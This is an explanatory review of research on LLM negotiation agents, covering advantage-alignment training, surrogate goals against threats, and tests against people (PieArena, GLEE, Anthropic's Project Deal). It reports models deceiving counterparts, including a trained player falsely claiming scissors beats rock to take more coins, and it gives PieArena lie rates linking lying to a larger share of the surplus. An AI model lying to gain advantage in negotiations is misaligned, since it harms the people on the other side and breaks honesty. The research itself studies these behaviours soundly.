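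An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the player would expect on average from that position. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it has a positive advantage for the model. Advantage alignment adds another term. Leaving out the discounting of distant rounds, the weight on the model's current action is

A₁ + β · A₂ · S,

where A₁ is the action's advantage for the model, A₂ is its advantage for the other player, S is the sum of the model's own advantages in earlier rounds, and β sets the strength of the added term.

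Suppose that β = 1 and that cooperating now lowers the model's payoff by 0.5 and raises the other player's by 1. If earlier rounds went well and S = 2, the weight is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, so the model becomes more likely to cooperate. If they went badly and S = −2, the weight is −0.5 − 2 = −2.5, so the model becomes less likely to. Helping the other player when S is positive teaches that player that it benefits from treating the model well.

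Piche and colleagues tested this in a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide ten coins, and each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both claim coins simultaneously. If they claim more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their claims. The best joint plan is to reveal the hands honestly and give all the coins to the player who values them more. Together the players then earn 100 points per round, or an average of 50 each if both win equally often.

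Training Qwen2.5-7B only on its own payoff produced players that claimed all the coins every time. The coins were then split evenly, and the players earned 50 and 5 points, an average of 27.5. The players usually told the truth about their hands, but they ignored this information when making their claims, so honesty did not preserve the joint gain.

The table gives average points per round. The joint-payoff model's reward was the sum of both players' points, the same idea as Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian reward.

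| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint payoff | Joint payoff | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Joint payoff | Own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage alignment | Advantage alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage alignment | Own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage alignment | Joint payoff | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Rewarding the joint payoff worked almost perfectly when both players had that reward, but a selfish opponent earned almost three times as many points as the joint-payoff player. Advantage alignment produced a smaller joint gain but protected much better against selfish opponents. Against a selfish player, a player trained with it earned only 1.3 points less than another selfish player would have. It also took some advantage of a player that always cooperated, so it did not cooperate unconditionally.

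The researchers then trained new selfish players against fixed opponents. Against the advantage-alignment model, the new player learned to cooperate, because claiming everything led to retaliation. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, it learned to take a larger share. The selfish players had been honest with each other, but this one sometimes got its larger share by falsely stating that scissors beat rock, a claim GPT-OSS-120B accepted.

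As in the Liar's Poker test of Solly, a better-trained opponent might still find a weakness. The training is also unreliable. Two of the eight runs with Qwen ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5 points each in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46, higher than the overall figure. All three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text. Those runs used the settings Piche and colleagues had chosen for Qwen, so different settings might have worked.

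The method also requires the other player's payoffs during training, though not afterwards. These are easy to obtain in simulated bargaining, but training on records of real negotiations would require estimating what each deal was worth to the other side.

### Surrogate goals for threats

Some bargaining losses occur when someone carries out a threat. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues studied surrogate goals as a way to make those threats less harmful. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that gives the other side something harmless to threaten.

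Suppose a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a $500 advertisement. The company says that if the owner refuses, it will spend $100 spreading rumours that would cost the restaurant $2,000. The owner's AI agent gives in 40 per cent of the time, and the company carries out its threat whenever the agent refuses. The owner loses an average of 0.4 × $500 + 0.6 × $2,000 = $1,400.

The owner makes the agent care as much about the company burning $100 of its own money as about the original threat. If the company threatens to burn the money instead, the agent still gives in 40 per cent of the time. When the agent refuses, burning the money doesn't harm the restaurant, so the owner's average loss falls to $200. The company earns an average of 0.4 × 500 − 0.6 × 100 = $140 with either threat. Researchers call this a safe Pareto improvement because the owner is better off and the company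 is no worse off.

For this to work, the agent has to respond to the harmless threat exactly as it would to the real one. Oesterheld and colleagues tried four methods with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are all old models by now:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- A three-step procedure used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation.
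- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.
- Direct fine-tuning taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats with the responses it would have given to ordinary ones.

Direct fine-tuning in this study was supervised imitation, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. On 101 scenarios, the researchers compared the probability of giving in to the surrogate threat with the original probability of giving in to the ordinary threat, and scored each method by the squared difference. Direct fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step procedure did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 scenarios.

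The agent should not start protecting banknotes when nobody is making a threat. In tests where money was at risk for other reasons, such as a fire, the three-step procedure changed the probability of the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for direct fine-tuning. The three-step procedure has a smaller effect because it leaves the model's ordinary response unchanged when it detects no surrogate threat.

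A surrogate goal does not make the agent harder to exploit. In the restaurant example, the company gets its $500 just as often, and it has no incentive to choose the harmless threat over the harmful one. The owner could create that incentive by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. This would work only if the company knew about the surrogate goal and believed the agent really had it.

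The goal could attract new threats. Someone who can't damage the restaurant's reputation can still burn $100, so an agent that gives in to any threat to do so would be easier to exploit than before. Models may already be vulnerable to this. In early tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, and the researchers had to tell them not to. Oesterheld and colleagues tested how the agents responded to written scenarios, and they proposed future work to measure how much other agents can extract from the ones they tested.

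## Negotiations with people

Most of the models described so far bargained with other models. In practice, a model may bargain with a person, such as someone selling a bicycle to a company's buying agent, or on behalf of one, such as an owner whose agent sells the bicycle. People may react to a model's offers differently from simulated sellers, and clients may be unable to tell whether their agent got a good price.

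### Business students against GPT-5

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, adapted cases from negotiation courses at an American business school. Each side has private payoffs, and the two have up to six rounds of free conversation to agree on one of the following:

- the price of a small multi-unit property
- an executive job offer with seven terms, including salary, location and start date
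- a short-term consulting contract with six terms
- the price of clearing storm debris from a homeowner's land
- a licence for a health product, with one payment up front and another if regulators approve it

A licence deal can create value as well as divide it. Suppose the inventor thinks approval has a 60 per cent chance and the company thinks it has a 20 per cent chance. By their own estimates, a $10 million bonus on approval is worth $6 million to the inventor but costs the company only $2 million.

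In the consulting case, students negotiated with each other and each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The 23 pairs of students averaged 87 per cent of the highest possible joint surplus. GPT-5 achieved 96 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 80 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75 per cent. Prompts that made a model track the other side's interests and plan each round raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 90 per cent, and no model that used them did significantly worse than the students. However, a model that cooperates well with its own copy may still misread a person.

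Students faced GPT-5 in two cases. When they sold the property, GPT-5 got an average of 60.3 per cent of the surplus in a balanced set of 68 deals. Its lead was statistically significant both with and without the planning prompts. In the executive job offer, GPT-5 always used the prompts. Students got 53.8 per cent across 40 deals, but their lead was not statistically significant.

In the property case, students always sold and GPT-5 always bought. There were no sales between two students and none with the roles reversed, so it is unclear how much of the 60.3 per cent came from the buyer's position. In the job offer, students played both roles, but they had just been coached on negotiations with several terms and did the exercise as a take-home assignment. Their better result could have come from the coaching, the setting or the type of negotiation.

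Zhu and colleagues used released models and report no training specific to negotiation, and the planning prompts don't change a model's weights. GPT-5's results therefore show how well a general-purpose model can negotiate against people recently trained in negotiation, but not which stage of its training produced the skill.

### What the surplus share leaves out

PieArena also measures how models reach their results. The table covers negotiations between models that were not given the planning prompts. The lie rates and reputation scores come from a judge's assessments of the transcripts, so they do not show what the students thought of GPT-5. A contract is valid if it follows the required format.

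| Model | Surplus share | Lie rate | Correct calculations | Valid contracts | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 22.6% | 99.6% | 98.6% | 0.641 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.7% | 39.9% | 94.6% | 98.8% | 0.637 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% | 26.8% | 83.0% | 68.3% | 0.632 |
| Grok 4 | 52.1% | 11.3% | 93.5% | 100% | 0.612 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.2% | 33.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.644 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 32.9% | 5.4% | 98.6% | 0.626 |

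A reward based on surplus share would score Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 almost the same, although Gemini lied at a much higher rate. Claude failed to follow the contract format in almost a third of cases, often because it added an explanation to an otherwise correct contract. GPT-4.1 got nearly half the surplus even though almost all its calculations were wrong. A client who relied on its arithmetic could be badly misinformed about a good deal.

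Zhu and colleagues estimate that always lying, compared with never lying, is associated with a surplus share 3.2 percentage points higher. They call the association strong, but at that rate, a model whose lie rate is 20 points higher than its opponent's would gain only about 0.6 points. GPT-5 did well without lying much. In the debris case, it had a lie rate of 29 per cent and a surplus share of 63 per cent without the planning prompts, and 13 and 60 per cent with them. Its opponents also used the prompts in the second condition, so the comparison is not exact.

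A lead of 0.1 in the reputation score is associated with a share of the surplus about 2.3 percentage points smaller, perhaps because negotiators who concede seem more pleasant. Rewarding reputation alone could therefore teach a model to concede. But a good reputation and a large share do not always conflict, since GPT-5 ranks near the top on both.

The models also rarely accepted deals worse than walking away, and 95 to 100 per cent of each model's deals met this standard. The researchers started with 326 candidate models and tested 13. Their screening probably raised these figures, because it removed models that did not reliably walk away from a sale when no acceptable deal was possible.

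### People in the GLEE games

In PieArena, the people had studied negotiation. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, instead recruited 3,405 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them a bonus that depended on their results. All of them played against Gemini 1.5 Flash, a released model with no reported negotiation training. There were three families of games:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, which can lose value for each of them with every round of delay.
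- In negotiation, a seller and a buyer take turns proposing a price for one item.
- In persuasion, a seller knows whether each product is good or bad and tries to get a buyer to pay a fixed price for it, over 20 rounds.

The interface gave the opponent a human name, and Shapira and colleagues state in their later work on predicting people's choices that nobody told the players their opponent was a model. People who know they face a model might bargain differently.

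The table shows each player's own gain relative to Gemini 1.5 Flash in the same role, statistically adjusted for the game's settings and the opponent.

| Role | People | Range across 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, makes the first offer | +6.6 | −6.9 to +1.4 |
| Bargaining, responds to the first offer | −17.1 | −1.5 to +2.6 |
| Negotiation, seller | −26.6 | 0 to +4.0 |
| Negotiation, buyer | −14.5 | 0 to +5.3 |
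| Persuasion, seller | +20.5 | −0.1 to +6.3 |
| Persuasion, buyer | +54.8 | 0 to +28.3 |

People did better than every model in three roles and worse than every model in the other three. In bargaining, they did better when they made the first offer and worse when they responded to it. The advantage of making the first offer does not explain this difference, because the table compares people and models in the same role. That advantage is small in theory. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, the first player gets 1/(1 + 0.9), or 52.6 per cent, of the total if both players lose 10 per cent with each round of delay.

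When a model made the first offer to a person, the correlation between that offer and the model's final payoff was 0.63. When a person made the first offer to a model, the correlation was only 0.18. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this difference may come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. But a first offer that is accepted becomes the final result, so if people accepted first offers more often than Gemini did, the correlation would be higher when the model went first even without anchoring. Comparing the counteroffers of people and models who rejected the same first offer would help separate the two explanations.

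The comparison also depends on one opponent, because the people faced only Gemini 1.5 Flash, while the models faced all 13 models. The adjustment assumes that an opponent has the same effect on everyone's gain, but Shapira and colleagues find that a model's results depend strongly on which model it plays.

### What model opponents may fail to teach

A model trained only against other models could learn the wrong opening offer. Suppose model buyers pay 45 for a bicycle whether the seller opens at 48 or 60, but people pay 45 after the low opening and 48 after the high one. Training against model buyers would not reward the seller for opening high, even though that would earn 3 more from people.

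The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained on price learned to open very low with a simulated seller, but a person might have ended the negotiation. Cicero was less exposed to this problem because it learned from human games.

Tests against models can also give a poor estimate of how a trained model would affect people. In GLEE, people did much worse than models at haggling over price, so a model trained to negotiate might take more from them than model tests suggest. But people did much better than models as buyers in the persuasion games, so tests with model buyers could overstate how many people would believe a misleading sales claim.

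Including people among the training opponents would help, but opponents can change while the model is learning. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes Milton, an agent entered in a GLEE competition with a changing mix of agents and people. Milton used programmed rules and statistical estimates, not a trained language model. Within 18 hours, the share of near-equal offers that the same named opponents accepted fell from 45 to 33 per cent. Milton's bargaining rating later rose to 2,431 and fell by nearly 400 within a day, although its play did not change.

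Galat and Rizoiu also tested a new rule for estimating the value of continuing to bargain, based on data from a period when opponents were becoming tougher. With this rule, their agent asked for too little and accepted offers too readily, so they dropped it. Training on old negotiation records could cause similar problems. The researchers don't report what share of the opponents were people, so the changes in opponents' behavior may mostly reflect updates to other agents.

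A separate experiment compared sellers who recommended every product with sellers who recommended only the good ones. If half the products are good and a good one is worth three times its price, a buyer still gains on average by buying everything. Recommending every product raised sales from 61 to 81 per cent of rounds in games like this, but lowered them by about 7 percentage points in games where following every recommendation would lose the buyer money. Purchases also declined more over the rounds when sellers recommended everything, and a reward based on the first sale would not capture this decline.

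### Claude agents in an employee market

*Project Deal* (2026) is Anthropic's account of a market in which AI agents traded belongings on behalf of its employees. Anthropic recruited 69 employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted to negotiate. An agent with these instructions then traded for each employee on Slack without consulting them again.

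Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the Opus runs was real, meaning that employees exchanged the actual goods, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Employees answered a survey about all four runs before learning which one was real.

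| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The price differences are large relative to the median sale price of $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate the effect if Opus agents found better opportunities.

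More deals are not necessarily better for the client. One agent bought its client the same model of snowboard he already owned. He might have been better off without it, even at a very low price.

Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on their chance of selling or on the prices they paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that prompting strategies did affect agents' results.

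Anthropic does not report training Opus or Haiku specifically for negotiation. The two models differ in size and perhaps in much of their training, so the gap between them cannot be traced to any one training stage.

### Client satisfaction as a reward

Employees rated deals by both kinds of agent as fair on average, with Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides and each end meant unfair to one side. These averages could hide a difference if 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 unfair to the seller. An agent that got good prices as both buyer and seller would then push the ratings in opposite directions, and the effects could cancel out.

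A better test is how employees ranked the complete results of each run. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

If a developer used these rankings as preference data, Opus's Bradley-Terry score would be ln(17/11), or about 0.44, higher than Haiku's. But with only 28 comparisons, the true share of clients who prefer Opus could plausibly be between about 43 and 79 per cent, so satisfaction might provide useful information about which agent is better, or none. If the true share is 61 per cent, about 170 comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish it from chance. A reward model could learn from such a weak signal with enough data.

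A larger dataset would not help clients judge a price when they have nothing to compare it with. Hindsight helped the raters in Liang and colleagues' shopping study, but an owner who gets $38 for a bike does not learn from the sale that another agent would have got $65. Unlike ordinary clients, employees in Project Deal saw the results of all four runs, yet 11 of the 28 still ranked the Haiku run higher. Some may have missed the difference in prices, and others may have preferred the items Haiku traded. The participants were also volunteers judging their own company's models, so other clients might be less easily satisfied.

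Satisfaction is therefore a weak substitute for price as a reward, but it can reveal mistakes that price does not. The snowboard buyer could have told Anthropic immediately that he already owned one, while a reward based on price would have favoured the purchase if it was cheap enough. A developer could calculate a price reward from the client's stated limit and separately ask whether the client wanted the item.

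Researchers could test this by training three copies of a model, one on satisfaction alone, one on price alone and one on both, and having all three trade for the same clients in parallel markets. They could then compare the copies' prices to see whether training on satisfaction weakened their bargaining, and ask clients which items they would return to see whether training on price led to unwanted purchases.
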